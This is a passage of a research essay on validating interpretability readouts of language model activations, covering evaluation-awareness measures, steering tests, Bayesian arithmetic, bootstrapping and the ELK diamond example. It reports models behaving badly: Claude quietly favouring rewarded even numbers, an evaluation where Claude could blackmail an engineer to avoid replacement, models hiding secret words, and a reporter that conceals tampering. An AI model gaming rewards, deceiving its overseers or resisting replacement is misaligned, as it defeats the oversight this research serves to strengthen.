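| Ordinary requests rewritten as exam questions | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The usual probe responded almost entirely to exam format. The other probe did much better, but all its conversational test prompts came from one dataset, so it may have learned that dataset's style. A similar comparison for Claude would need both real requests that look like exam questions and tests that look like ordinary requests.

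The verbalizer could also be drawing the conclusion itself. It started as a copy of Claude, so it could pick up the gist of a chemistry exam from an activation and add that this must be an evaluation. That would explain the difference between evaluations and real use, and the effect of the rewrites. This explanation fits the steering results less well, because the questions stayed the same. But steering may have changed Claude's responses, which the descriptions were based on. To check, researchers could run the steered responses through an unsteered Claude and see whether the descriptions still mention tests.

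Another weakness of steering is that the direction depends on how the researchers word their prompts. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) built 36 directions for each of ten open models by combining six ways of announcing an evaluation with six ways of describing ordinary use. Directions built with the same wording on different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction, but the cosine fell to 0.37 when the wordings differed. The wording also determined whether larger models seemed more or less aware of tests. Among four Qwen models, the correlation between size and score ranged from -0.82 to 0.94 when only the description of ordinary use changed.

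Noël's models are much smaller than Claude, and the finding concerns the method, not whether models recognise tests. Still, the Claude result would be more convincing if it held for directions built from several differently worded pairs of prompts.

The two flagged Claude Code transcripts suggest another explanation, that the measure may respond to evaluations as a topic. Claude can discuss how to design a test without thinking that it is in one. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argue that a measure must also be distinct from measures of other things. They cite a test of social intelligence whose parts correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, no more strongly than with parts of a test of mental alertness. The equivalent check for evaluation awareness would be to run the measure on many ordinary conversations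 about exams and benchmarks. Finding that it rarely flagged them would be as useful as the high rates on evaluations.

### Editing a readout and steering with the difference

If a readout describes something the model uses, changing the readout and writing the change back into the model should alter what the model does. A natural language autoencoder makes this possible because its reconstructor turns text into activations. Researchers edit the original description $z$ to get $z'$, reconstruct an activation from each, and take the difference:

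$$\Delta = AR(z') - AR(z), \qquad h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}.$$

Here $h$ is the model's real activation and $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. Using the difference largely cancels errors common to both reconstructions.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on the couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". In the description, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", and they steered Claude only at the end of the first line. With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction, instead of adding the difference, had no effect on Claude Opus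 4.6.

Since the edited description contained the word "mouse", the steering might have made Claude more likely to write "mouse" whether or not it was planning a rhyme. Another experiment avoided this problem. Claude's instructions included a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and a user asked for a random odd number. Claude almost always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The researchers then edited the descriptions, changing statements that even numbers earned a reward to say that they earned a penalty. When they steered with the difference at a single token of the instructions, Claude gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random direction, and it still always answered with a number.

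This is better evidence because the edit didn't name the answer it produced. But Claude's behaviour in this setting depends on the size of the reward and on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the experiment through Anthropic's public interface. A random direction is also a weak control. A direction from an equally large edit to an unrelated part of the description would be a better one.

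Šekrst and Geld argue that an intervention is direct evidence about faithfulness, because it can refute an explanation of what an activation was doing. This is true of Lindsey's Texas experiment, which suppressed a feature the researchers had found in the model. Editing a description is weaker evidence, because the reconstructor can add a new idea to an activation whether or not the old one was there. Suppose a verbalizer's output describes a letter's writer as a nurse, and researchers change "nurse" to "pilot". Steering the model with the edited description might make it talk about aeroplanes even if it had never represented the writer as a nurse.

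Researchers could also test the original readout by editing descriptions they know to be wrong. If changing a false "nurse" to "pilot" steers the model just as well as changing a true one, successful steering isn't evidence that the original description was correct. Repeating the edits with a reconstructor trained separately from the verbalizer would also help, since Dingeto found that the two can give words a private meaning when trained together.

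In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) list common weaknesses of causal tests on language models. An intervention may affect several behaviours or work on one input but not on a similar one, and different interventions may produce the same change. They want researchers to make claims that an experiment could refute. For the rhyme, that would mean deciding in advance how often "mouse" had to appear and what result would count against the description.

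### Two methods that agree

In the rigged-tool case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used feature tracing to support the verbalizer's account that Claude had worked out 491 for itself. The tracing also indicated that Claude drew on both its own answer and the tool's result when it replied, but relied more on its own answer.

This agreement is stronger evidence the more the two methods differ. Campbell and Fiske point out that measures can agree because they share a method, even when they measure different things. In one early study, ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated at 0.63 with ratings of their voices, presumably because a rater's general impression affected both. Asking the same verbalizer twice is close to repeating one measurement, and asking a verbalizer trained with different summaries is only slightly more independent.

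Feature tracing is partly independent of the verbalizer. It doesn't use the verbalizer's text, and researchers can check a feature labelled "ends with 91" on other sums. But both methods read the same network and rely on components trained to reconstruct its activations. The researchers also read the verbalizer's descriptions before tracing the features, so they knew what to look for. An independent team could trace the features and write down its own explanation before reading the descriptions and comparing the two.

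The useful finding was that Claude relied on 491 more than on the tool, since a model able to do the sum could be expected to have 491 somewhere in its activations. The agreement also covered only part of the readout, because the descriptions mentioned deception and the tracing didn't address it. The researchers thought Claude had noticed the discrepancy and hadn't planned to deceive anyone, because the descriptions didn't mention deception until Claude gave its answer.

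Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features generally supported the descriptions, but that the descriptions often made more specific claims than the features could confirm. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* shows that errors in such details can be hard to detect. In one experiment, a monitoring model used descriptions to tell the true account of an activation from another account. It was right in all 320 comparisons when the other account was of a different activation, but only 56 to 64 per cent of the time when it was a fluent account of the same activation with one, two or four false claims. So a second method might confirm that an activation came from a chemistry exam but barely check the claim that Claude suspected a test.

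### When a readout doesn't mention something

The conclusion that Claude hadn't planned to deceive anyone relied on earlier descriptions not mentioning deception. The awareness study shows why this is weak evidence. In one of its evaluations, Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. This was the only evaluation where Claude wrote, in more than 5 per cent of transcripts, that it might be in a test. The verbalizer's measure flagged fewer transcripts there than the number in which Claude wrote this.

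Sampling explains some of this. If the suspicion is present at 60 of the 3,000 tokens in a response, a random sample of 50 tokens will miss all of them about 36 per cent of the time, since $0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to where Claude wrote the suspicion didn't mention it, so more samples might not have helped.

A model trained to read activations can also learn not to report something. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) made Taboo models from Qwen3-8B, each with one of five secret words, and trained activation oracles on activations from these models and from the original. An oracle trained on the model hiding "leaf" was worse at finding "leaf" than the other oracles were. Among models trained only on the hinting game, oracles trained on the original model named the secret word 94 per cent of the time, compared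 with 71 per cent for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35 per cent for those trained on a model with the same secret.

Each oracle's blind spot was specific to the word it was trained on. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" gave much more probability to "moon" than to "leaf", and the oracle trained on "moon" favored "leaf". Models that refused to discuss their secrets were harder for every oracle to read, and the oracles differed less on them.

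The information had still reached the oracle. Linear probes could identify the secret word from the oracle's own activations far more often than the one time in five expected by chance, but the oracle's later layers made the word an unlikely answer. When Bersia and Gaintseva undid the changes oracle training had made to a group of middle layers, the word became more likely again. The oracles were often confident in wrong answers, so keeping only confident answers wouldn't have revealed the problem.

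A plausible explanation is that traces of "leaf" were present throughout the oracle's training but were almost never the answer to a question, so the oracle learned to ignore them. Similarly, a verbalizer trained on a model that always suspects it is being tested could learn to leave out the suspicion, because mentioning it would help little. In the same way, one verbalizer stopped mentioning Carthage when the remark was the same for every activation.

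Blind spots of this kind aren't inevitable. The verbalizer in the audit of Claude Haiku 3.5 started as a copy of the altered model and still mentioned reward-model biases. Bersia and Gaintseva also studied only one base model and a few simple secrets. An auditor can reduce the risk by also using an oracle trained on a version of the model from before it could have learned the secret. Training the same reader for longer may not help, since Bazzani and Mossing found that natural language autoencoders improved on every auditing task early in training but later got worse at some.

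### A model trained to mark the tests it recognises

To measure how often a method misses unspoken suspicion, researchers need to know which prompts the model recognised as tests. Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism for this purpose from the open model Qwen3.5-27B. They trained it on about 164,000 synthetic documents about fictional models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught the model to stop discussing evaluations and the symbol in its written reasoning but keep adding the symbol to its answers.

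The symbol is itself a measure of something unobservable, so Donnelly and colleagues had to validate it too. The model used it on 99.7 per cent of questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, but on only 14.8 per cent of prompts from real conversations. When the instructions said that the interaction was not an evaluation, the rate on MMLU fell to 0.1 per cent. The questions hadn't changed, so their format alone can't explain the symbol. But the model may have been applying the rule to what its instructions said, without changing any belief. When the instructions instead said that the model was in deployment, the rate was still 98.3 per cent. Donnelly and colleagues point out that developers can also evaluate a deployed model, so the two statements aren't equivalent.

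They then tested whether three kinds of method could predict the symbol from earlier activations. The methods had been developed on the original Qwen, so they contained no information about what the symbol meant. One of them, the Jacobian Lens, estimates which words an activation makes the network more likely to write later. The scores below are median AUROCs across four sets of prompts, where guessing would score 0.5.

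| Method | Best median AUROC |
|---|---|
| Jacobian Lens | 0.717 |
| Linear probes | 0.661 |
| Activation oracles | 0.632 |

These results come from the best of many versions of each method, so they probably overstate how well the methods work. The same base model without its oracle training reached 0.580 when the researchers also picked its best version. On one of the four sets, the best version of every method scored close to chance.

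Some of the errors may be in the labels. The model rarely used the symbol on tasks that required it to act through software tools, even when its instructions included an explicit statement that it was in an evaluation. It may have recognised some of those tests without marking them. Similar omissions on the four sets would lower even a perfect detector's score. Timing could also lower the scores, because the best results came from activations just before the model began reasoning, and it may have recognised some tests only later. Even so, a negative result from any of these methods wouldn't be good evidence that a model had no suspicion.

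Donnelly and colleagues' model would be useful for testing natural language autoencoders, though they didn't test any. The model answers the same MMLU questions with the symbol under one set of instructions but almost never uses it under another, so a verbalizer that reported a suspected test in both cases would probably be responding to the exam format.

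## Combining the two kinds of evidence, with worked numbers

Take the readout "the writer of this letter is a nurse". It can be wrong because the extraction method misreported the model or because the model was wrong about the writer. Three probabilities capture this:

- $f$ is the chance that the readout is faithful.
- $a$ is the chance that the claim is true if the model represents it.
- $b$ is the chance that the claim is true if the model does not represent it.

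The readout is either faithful or not, so the chance that the claim is true is the average of $a$ and $b$, weighted by how likely each case is:

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{readout}) = f a + (1-f)\,b.$$

The inputs in the examples below are invented. Suppose the model is right about 80 per cent of the writers it represents as nurses, and an unfaithful "nurse" readout is true 10 per cent of the time, so $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.1$. If the method is faithful 90 per cent of the time, the probability that the claim is true is $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.73$. If it is faithful 30 per cent of the time, the probability is 0.31. Even a method that is always faithful reaches only 0.80, because the model is wrong about one in five of the writers it represents as nurses.

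The formula is equivalent to $b + f(a-b)$. If nobody has validated the method, $f$ could be anything from 0 to 1, so the probability could be anything from 0.1 to 0.8. For a claim about the model's own state, such as "the model suspects a test", $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0, so the probability is $f$.

Researchers can estimate $f$ from tests with planted facts, though even 60 tests without an error are compatible with an error rate of about 5 per cent. They can estimate $a$ by measuring how often the target model is right about the subject, and can roughly estimate $b$ using an interpreter that is given the text but no activations. All three values can vary with the kind of claim, so a value of $f$ measured on claims about the topics of texts shouldn't be used for claims about intentions.

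### Adding an independent check

Suppose an old register lists the names of 80 per cent of nurses and, because people share names, also matches 5 per cent of everyone else. A match is 16 times as likely for a nurse as for a writer who is not a nurse, so finding one multiplies the odds that the writer is a nurse by 16. A probability of 0.73 is odds of about 2.7 to 1. Multiplying by 16 gives about 43 to 1, which is a probability of 0.98. In the same way, a probability of 0.31 rises to 0.88.

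The next table compares this check with a weaker one and a much stricter one. The weaker check might be whether the writer lives near a hospital.

| Check | True claims that pass | False claims that pass | Probability after a pass, $f = 0.3$ | Probability after a pass, $f = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Weak | 60% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Register | 80% | 5% | 0.88 | 0.98 |
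| Very strict | 80% | 0.1% | 0.997 | 0.9995 |

Validating the method matters most when the check on the claim is weak or absent. Replacing the poor method with the good one adds 42 percentage points without a check, 40 with the weak check, 10 with the register, and almost nothing with the strictest check. This is why a mathematician who has a proof of the claim can ignore how reliable gradient attribution is.

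If the claim fails the check because the writer's name isn't in the register, the probability falls to 0.36 with the good method and 0.09 with the poor one. A biologist might reasonably retest the claim from the good method and drop the one from the poor method.

These figures assume that the check's errors are independent of the model's. Suppose instead that ward slang misleads both, so that the check passes half of the writers whom the model wrongly represents as nurses, but still only 5 per cent of the other false claims. After a pass, the probabilities are then 0.86 and 0.80 instead of 0.98 and 0.88. The good method's probability falls further because most of its false claims come from the model's mistakes, which this check is more likely to pass.

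### What a confirmed claim shows about the method

Suppose someone phones the writer, who is indeed a nurse. The readout might have been faithful, or it might have been a lucky guess. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that it was faithful:

$$P(\text{faithful} \mid \text{true}) = \frac{f a}{f a + (1-f)\,b}.$$

With $f = 0.3$, $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.1$, this is $0.24/0.31$, or about 0.77, so confirming the claim has made faithfulness much more likely. But if the letter mentions "my patients" and the interpreter could have recovered those words, an unfaithful readout might be true 70 per cent of the time. With $b = 0.7$, the probability is $0.24/0.73$, or about 0.33, hardly more than the 0.3 before the phone call.

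Verified claims therefore validate a method only when the interpreter was unlikely to reach them otherwise. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of $a$ to $b$, which is 8 in the first case and about 1.1 in the second. If the interpreter is better informed than the target model, the ratio can fall below 1, and a true claim is then evidence that the readout did not come from the model. With $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.9$, confirming the claim lowers the probability that the readout is faithful from 0.30 to 0.22.

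The share of true claims alone can't distinguish these situations. A method with $f = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$ produces true claims 73 per cent of the time, and so does a method with $f = 0.3$ and $b = 0.7$. The second method would suit a biologist as well as the first, but it wouldn't suit an auditor, because most of its readouts would be the interpreter's guesses.

### Track records

A longer record has the same limitation. Suppose researchers think a method is equally likely to be good ($f = 0.9$) or poor ($f = 0.3$), and they verify ten of its claims, of which seven are true. If $b = 0.1$, the record is about 24 times as likely to come from the good method:

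$$\left(\frac{0.73}{0.31}\right)^{7}\left(\frac{0.27}{0.69}\right)^{3} \approx 24.$$

The probability that the method is good rises from 0.50 to 0.96. If $b = 0.7$, the good method produces true claims 79 per cent of the time and the poor one 73 per cent. The same record then lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.45, and ten true claims out of ten would raise it only to 0.69. We would learn about the method faster by checking claims that an interpreter without the activations would usually get wrong than by checking more claims of this kind.

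Repeated readouts can also be evidence against a method. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann model an instrument that is either fully reliable or gives random answers. They prove that a second positive report from the same instrument, about a different consequence of a hypothesis, sometimes makes the hypothesis less likely.

In this example with invented numbers, an auditor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model is secretly loyal to a company. If it is, 30 per cent of its activations represent the company, and if it isn't, 1 per cent do. The auditor also thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the verbalizer is unreliable and mentions the company 90 per cent of the time, whatever the activation represents. The first mention raises the probability of loyalty to 57 per cent, but a second, from another activation, lowers it to 53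 per cent. A reliable verbalizer would rarely mention the company twice in a row even if the model were loyal, so the two mentions are mostly evidence that the verbalizer is unreliable. The probability that it is reliable falls to 15 per cent after the first mention and 5 per cent after the second.

Bovens and Hartmann also find that two positive reports from one instrument can support a claim more than one from each of two instruments, because consistent answers suggest that the instrument isn't answering at random. Suppose a claim has an even chance of being true, each instrument has a 30 per cent chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one answers "yes" 20 per cent of the time. One "yes" raises the probability of the claim to 0.76. A second "yes" raises it to 0.92 if it comes from the same instrument and to 0.91 if it comes from another.

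That result assumes that an unreliable instrument gives a new random answer each time. Claveau criticises this assumption in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*. It also fits verbalizers badly, because some of them tend to repeat the same error, such as writing "book" when the model is hiding another word. If an unreliable verbalizer always repeats its first answer, the second "yes" leaves the probability at 0.76. Bovens and Hartmann point out that an unreliable instrument might also accurately measure something else. For example, an activation oracle might recover the text instead of reading the model's beliefs.

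### Many claims, few of them true

How useful a check is, even one that looked as strong as the register of nurses, depends on what share of the claims put through it are true. Suppose we apply a check with the same error rates to 1,000 candidate claims, of which 20 are true. It passes 80 per cent of the true claims, which is 16, and 5 per cent of the 980 false ones, which is 49. Only 16 of the 65 claims that pass, or about 25 per cent, are therefore true.

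Validation helps by raising the share of true claims on the list. If the poor method from the first example supplied the 1,000 claims, 310 would be true. The check would pass 248 of those and about 35 false ones, so 88 per cent of the claims that passed would be true. With the good method, 98 per cent would be true. The check would have to be run an average of 4 times for each true claim it passed with the poor method and fewer than 2 times with the good one, compared with about 63 times with the original list.

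A second check with the same error rates would reduce the original 65 surviving claims to about 13 true and 2 false ones. But the second check has to make different mistakes, because repeating the first check on the same data would pass the same 49 false claims again. This is why the Alzheimer's researchers, who chose 11 measurements from 2,478 candidates, needed new patients.

Researchers also have to report how many attempts they made. Someone who tests 20 false claims has a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass, since $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$. If they publish only that one, readers will think it had a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. The same problem arises when researchers try a method on 20 layers or with 20 prompts and report the best result.

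Choosing which readouts to follow up can also change $f$. Suppose an auditor collects 10,000 descriptions, of which 9,000 are faithful. Ten of the faithful descriptions mention a hidden objective. Of the 1,000 unfaithful ones, 1 per cent falsely mention a hidden objective, which gives another ten. Overall, 90 per cent of the descriptions are faithful, but only half of the twenty that the auditor will investigate are. The auditor therefore needs an error rate for alarming descriptions in particular, because an average over all descriptions would be badly misleading.

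### Checking a gauge against itself

All these calculations require a value for $f$, but for many claims about a model's beliefs we have no known answers to estimate it from. Researchers may then be tempted to judge the method by its own readouts.

Philosophers know this mistake from a debate about reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Jonathan Vogel raised an objection to this view in 2000, and Titelbaum goes through it step by step in *Tell Me You Love Me*. A driver called Roxanne has a reliable fuel gauge but no evidence that it is reliable. She sees that the gauge reads "full" and believes that the tank is full. She then deduces that the gauge is right this time. After many days of this, she notes that the gauge has been right every time and concludes that it is reliable.

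According to reliabilism, Roxanne's beliefs about the gauge's reading and about the tank are both justified, and the rest is ordinary reasoning. But she has never compared the gauge with anything. Philosophers call her procedure bootstrapping. Titelbaum shows that the problem can arise without the final generalisation. If Roxanne already knew that the gauge was either always right or always wrong, she could deduce from a single reading that it was reliable. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem extends beyond reliabilism to any theory that lets people gain justified beliefs from a source before they have reason to think it reliable.

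A researcher would be bootstrapping if they took a verbalizer's description as proof of what the model represented, and then counted the description as correct because it matched that supposed proof. After a hundred descriptions, the verbalizer would have a perfect record regardless of how accurate it was.

Titelbaum traces the problem to what he calls a no-lose investigation. Roxanne knows in advance that nothing she observes will count against the gauge. She is certain to get the same result whether or not the gauge works, so by Bayes' theorem it should leave her confidence unchanged. In another of his examples, a king who wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man orders him to describe his conquests, truthfully if he has had any and convincingly if he hasn't. The king will hear much the same stories either way. Training a verbalizer until its claims about beliefs convince a judge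 who can't check them would have the same flaw.

The reconstruction loss of a natural language autoencoder is a better test than this, because a bad description can raise it. But a claim about a detail can almost never fail the test, since Dingeto found that false details rarely raise the loss detectably.

In *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, Barnett (2013) thinks Roxanne goes wrong on the first day, when she believes the gauge about the fuel. He compares her with Raymond, who visits an island where knights answer every question correctly, knaves answer incorrectly and fools answer at random. Raymond asks a stranger whether he is a knight and believes the answer. In Barnett's view, people shouldn't trust a questionable source on any subject, including its own reliability. Asking an activation oracle how confident it is resembles Raymond's question, and the calibration study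 found the stated confidence numbers useless.

This rule doesn't hinder a biologist who uses readouts only as suggestions to test, since she doesn't need to believe them. But if every source must first be checked by another, the rule may make knowledge impossible. James Van Cleve argued in 2003 that any theory immune to bootstrapping is open to scepticism. *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* says reliabilists can instead accept that their view permits circular reasoning and argue that this is less objectionable than it seems. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* concludes that no solution seems completely satisfactory.

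Roxanne can easily check her gauge by putting a dipstick in the tank. Titelbaum complains that philosophers rarely explain what would make the dipstick independent. In practice, a check is useful if its result would probably be different were the gauge broken.

A source can sometimes fail a test that uses only its own results. Cohen considers someone who tests their colour vision just by looking at things. If the colours kept changing, the person would have reason to distrust their vision. But if red things always looked green, nothing would seem wrong. Consistency can therefore rule out some faults, but not a systematic one.

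### How scientists validated thermometers

Early users of thermometers had no independent way to check their readings. *How scientists made temperature measurable*, by Granados Mateo, describes this problem, drawing on the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang's 2004 book *Inventing Temperature*. If you mark the freezing and boiling points of water on a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer, and divide the distance between the marks evenly, the two will disagree in the middle. Lecture notes from NYU reproduce figures from the book in which a mercury thermometer reads 50 degrees when an alcohol one reads 44 and a water one reads 26. To find out which liquid expands evenly with temperature, you would need a thermometer you already trusted.

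Even the boiling point of water was hard to establish, and in 1776 the best thermometers differed on it by several degrees Fahrenheit. Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air. The water then reached 112.2°C before boiling explosively. Scientists eventually found that steam at standard pressure was a more dependable reference than boiling water. Chang concludes that people have to manufacture fixed points when nature doesn't provide usable ones.

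Model organisms are models deliberately trained to have a known property, such as a secret, so that researchers can test whether an interpretability method finds it. How they are trained affects how useful the test is. Cywiński and colleagues found that their first training data made the secrets too easy to read.

In the nineteenth century, the French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to compare thermometers without knowing the true temperature. He varied details that shouldn't matter and checked whether thermometers of the same type still agreed. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of one another. This gave scientists a good reason to prefer air thermometers, though it didn't prove that they were right.

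Researchers can use Regnault's test on extraction methods without knowing the right answers. Noël's directions for evaluation awareness do badly on it because rewording the prompts changed them substantially. Natural language autoencoders also have a problem here because the summaries they start from affect the claims they later produce.

A method could pass the test and still have a systematic fault. Several verbalizers of the same design might all report an exam format as "the model suspects a test" and agree perfectly. Comparing different types of instrument helps reveal such faults. The French physicist Claude Pouillet used an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple, which measures temperature electrically, to find the freezing point of mercury, and their results converged on about -40°C.

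Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. Scientists begin with a standard they can't fully justify, use it to build a better one and then correct the original. Granados Mateo adds that the justification comes afterwards, from the success of the corrections.

Chang doesn't think this process shows that measurements correspond more closely to reality. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, replies that agreement between methods with different assumptions is evidence of something stable in the world. For example, Jean Perrin and Robert Millikan got similar values for Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard quantity of a substance, using methods that relied on different theories. Perrin used the random motion of small particles in a fluid, and Millikan used the electric charge of oil drops.

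Isaac argues that the methods' agreement on the value of the constant is strong evidence for that value, because none of them assumed it. Their agreement isn't the same kind of evidence that matter consists of particles, which all of them assumed. This distinction is useful for interpretability. If a probe and a verbalizer both indicate that a model suspects it is being tested, but researchers developed both on tests that looked like exams, their agreement doesn't show whether the model suspects a test or just recognizes the format.

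The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes two requirements in recent accounts of measurement. Results should agree across instruments, environments and models, which suggests they aren't artefacts. The assumptions behind the results should also fit background theory, which helps show that the instruments are measuring the intended quantity. Physicists eventually had a detailed theory of heat to meet the second requirement, but researchers have no comparable theory of belief in neural networks, so agreement between their methods shows less.

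Agreement between two methods can even lower confidence in them. Bovens and Hartmann show this for an instrument that scientists calibrate against another imperfect one. Suppose a verbalizer has a 50 per cent chance of being reliable, a second method has a 60 per cent chance, and each returns "yes" half the time if it is unreliable. Both return "yes" for the same two claims. The probability that the verbalizer is reliable rises to 74 per cent if each claim had an even chance of being true, but falls to 21 per cent if each had only a 10 per cent chance. In the second case, the more likely explanation is that both methods are unreliable and happened to return "yes".

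A specific free-text answer would be much harder to match by luck than a "yes". But two language models can make the same sensible guess, so agreement between verbalizers needs to be compared with what the same language models would write without the activations.

Thermometers were also a problem outside the range in which scientists had tested them. According to NYU's notes, Regnault's comparisons went up to only about 340°C. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how much clay shrank in them. His critics had other standards, each as poorly established as his, and their main strength was that they agreed with one another. An auditor who tests a method on planted secret words and then uses it to read a model's own intentions is in a similar position.

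### Which evidence to seek

How much evidence someone needs depends on what a mistake would cost. Bovens and Hartmann suggest turning their model into a decision procedure, and give the example of treating a patient only if the probability of a disease exceeds some threshold. If acting on a false claim costs $C$ and ignoring a true one costs $M$, it is worth acting when $P \times M$ is greater than $(1-P) \times C$, which means when

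$$P > \frac{C}{C+M}.$$

Suppose an auditor thinks that ignoring a real hidden objective would be nine times as bad as investigating a false alarm. The threshold is 0.10, so a readout with a probability of 0.31 is well worth investigating. A health service might think that adopting a useless blood test would be 19 times as bad as delaying a good one. Its threshold would be 0.95, so a claim at 0.88 would need more evidence, while one at 0.98 would be good enough.

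The table applies this to claims that are more or less easy to check.

| How checkable the claim is | If an error is cheap | If an error is costly |
|---|---|---|
| A quick, strong check exists, as for claims about the input text | Check each claim before using it. Validating the method adds little. | Add a second check that would make different mistakes, and report how many claims went through both. |
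| The check is slow or weak, as for a biomarker | Use the method's success rate on similar claims to decide what to test first. | Measure the method's error rates on similar known cases, then test the claim on new data with a pass mark fixed in advance. |
| Only the network could settle it, as for beliefs and intentions | Treat the readout as a lead. Compare it with what the interpreter produces without the activations. | Measure misses and false alarms on many relevant model organisms. Look for agreement from a method with different assumptions, and test whether changing the supposed belief changes behaviour. If this evidence is missing, don't let the decision depend on the readout. |

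## Eliciting latent knowledge: when a wrong method passes every available test

An error rate measured on known cases is useful only if the method behaves the same way on unknown ones. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes how this condition could fail. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras, locks and other machinery. People can watch the camera feed, but the system operates the machinery in sequences too complicated for them to follow.

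The core of the system is a predictor, a network that takes the camera feed so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search procedure tries many sequences and picks one whose predicted video looks good to people. But a video of the diamond on its pedestal looks just as good if a thief has hung a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and taken the real one.

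To predict that video correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering in some form. The theft is then latent knowledge, meaning the model represents it but doesn't include it in its output. Whether the diamond is gone is a plain fact about the world, unlike whether a model suspects a test. People understand the question but can't answer it from the video.

The obvious solution is to train a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in ordinary language. The reporter is an extraction method and its answers are readouts. People can label training examples only when they are sure what happened, so a weak AI runs the vault during training, and any tampering it attempts is obvious on camera. The hope is that the reporter will still answer honestly when a much more capable AI takes over.

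### Two reporters with the same score

Christiano and colleagues compare two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. For example, the predictor might represent what is at each position in the building, while a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a thief's bag or out of the country. The direct translator finds the diamond's position and answers with the matching human category.

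The human simulator takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, and answers with what a person would conclude from them. The table shows how each reporter would answer "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
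| A clumsy thief takes it | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A skilled thief takes it and fakes the picture | The diamond | No | Yes | None they can be sure of |

Let $v$ be the actions and video, $q$ a question and $H(v,q)$ the answer a person would give, which serves as the training label. The human simulator also outputs $H(v,q)$, so it always gets a perfect score. The direct translator outputs $T(s,q)$, the answer implied by the predictor's internal state $s$. It gets a perfect score if $T(s,q) = H(v,q)$ for every training question, which is true when people label only the cases they are sure of and are never wrong.

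If the people labelling the data sometimes make mistakes, the direct translator scores lower than the human simulator. If 1 per cent of the labels are wrong, the human simulator would score 100 per cent and a perfect direct translator 99 per cent, so a developer who chose the higher-scoring reporter would choose the wrong one.

Verifying more answers doesn't help, because both reporters give the same answer whenever people can verify it from the video. Even after 3,000 correct answers, a developer couldn't tell which reporter was giving them.

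### The worst case and the typical case

Christiano and colleagues use a game to look for a solution. A "builder" proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker" describes a situation in which it would produce a dishonest reporter. The situation has to be possible, but it can be unlikely. The breaker also has to show that the reporter's answer is plainly wrong, that the model understands the question, and that the model has the information to answer correctly.

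"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses this worst-case standard because a strategy that works on human-level systems might fail on more capable ones soon afterwards, leaving too little time to develop another. Research is also faster this way, since people can often think of a counterexample faster than they can run an experiment. But the standard is very demanding, especially as the builder may use only slightly more computing power than it takes to train the predictor alone. When the report appeared, Christiano gave about a 50 per cent chance that a worst-case solution exists.

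One could object that failures nobody expects are a poor guide to what training will do. The predictor has already worked out where the diamond is, so translating that knowledge might be the easiest way to answer, whereas the human simulator needs a model of how people reason. Christiano and colleagues agree that the simple strategy might work, and note that optimists about AI alignment often seem to assume that something like it will.

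This objection has some force for language models because they learned from human writing and may share many human concepts. But the same training gave them a lot of practice at predicting what people would write, which is the skill a human simulator needs. Nobody can settle by argument alone how often training produces each kind of reporter, but the counterexample does show that a perfect score on checkable questions doesn't prove a reporter is honest.

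### Proposed remedies and their counterexamples

Developers could try to include cases where the testers know something the camera doesn't show. For example, a trusted person could operate the vault, tamper with it in a way that would fool anyone watching, and then label the result. This is a known-answer test, much like planting a secret in a model. Suppose the direct translator gets 95 per cent of these questions right and the human simulator, which repeats the viewers' mistakes, gets 20 per cent. Five correct answers out of five would favour the direct translator by $(0.95/0.2)^5$, or about 2,400 to 1.

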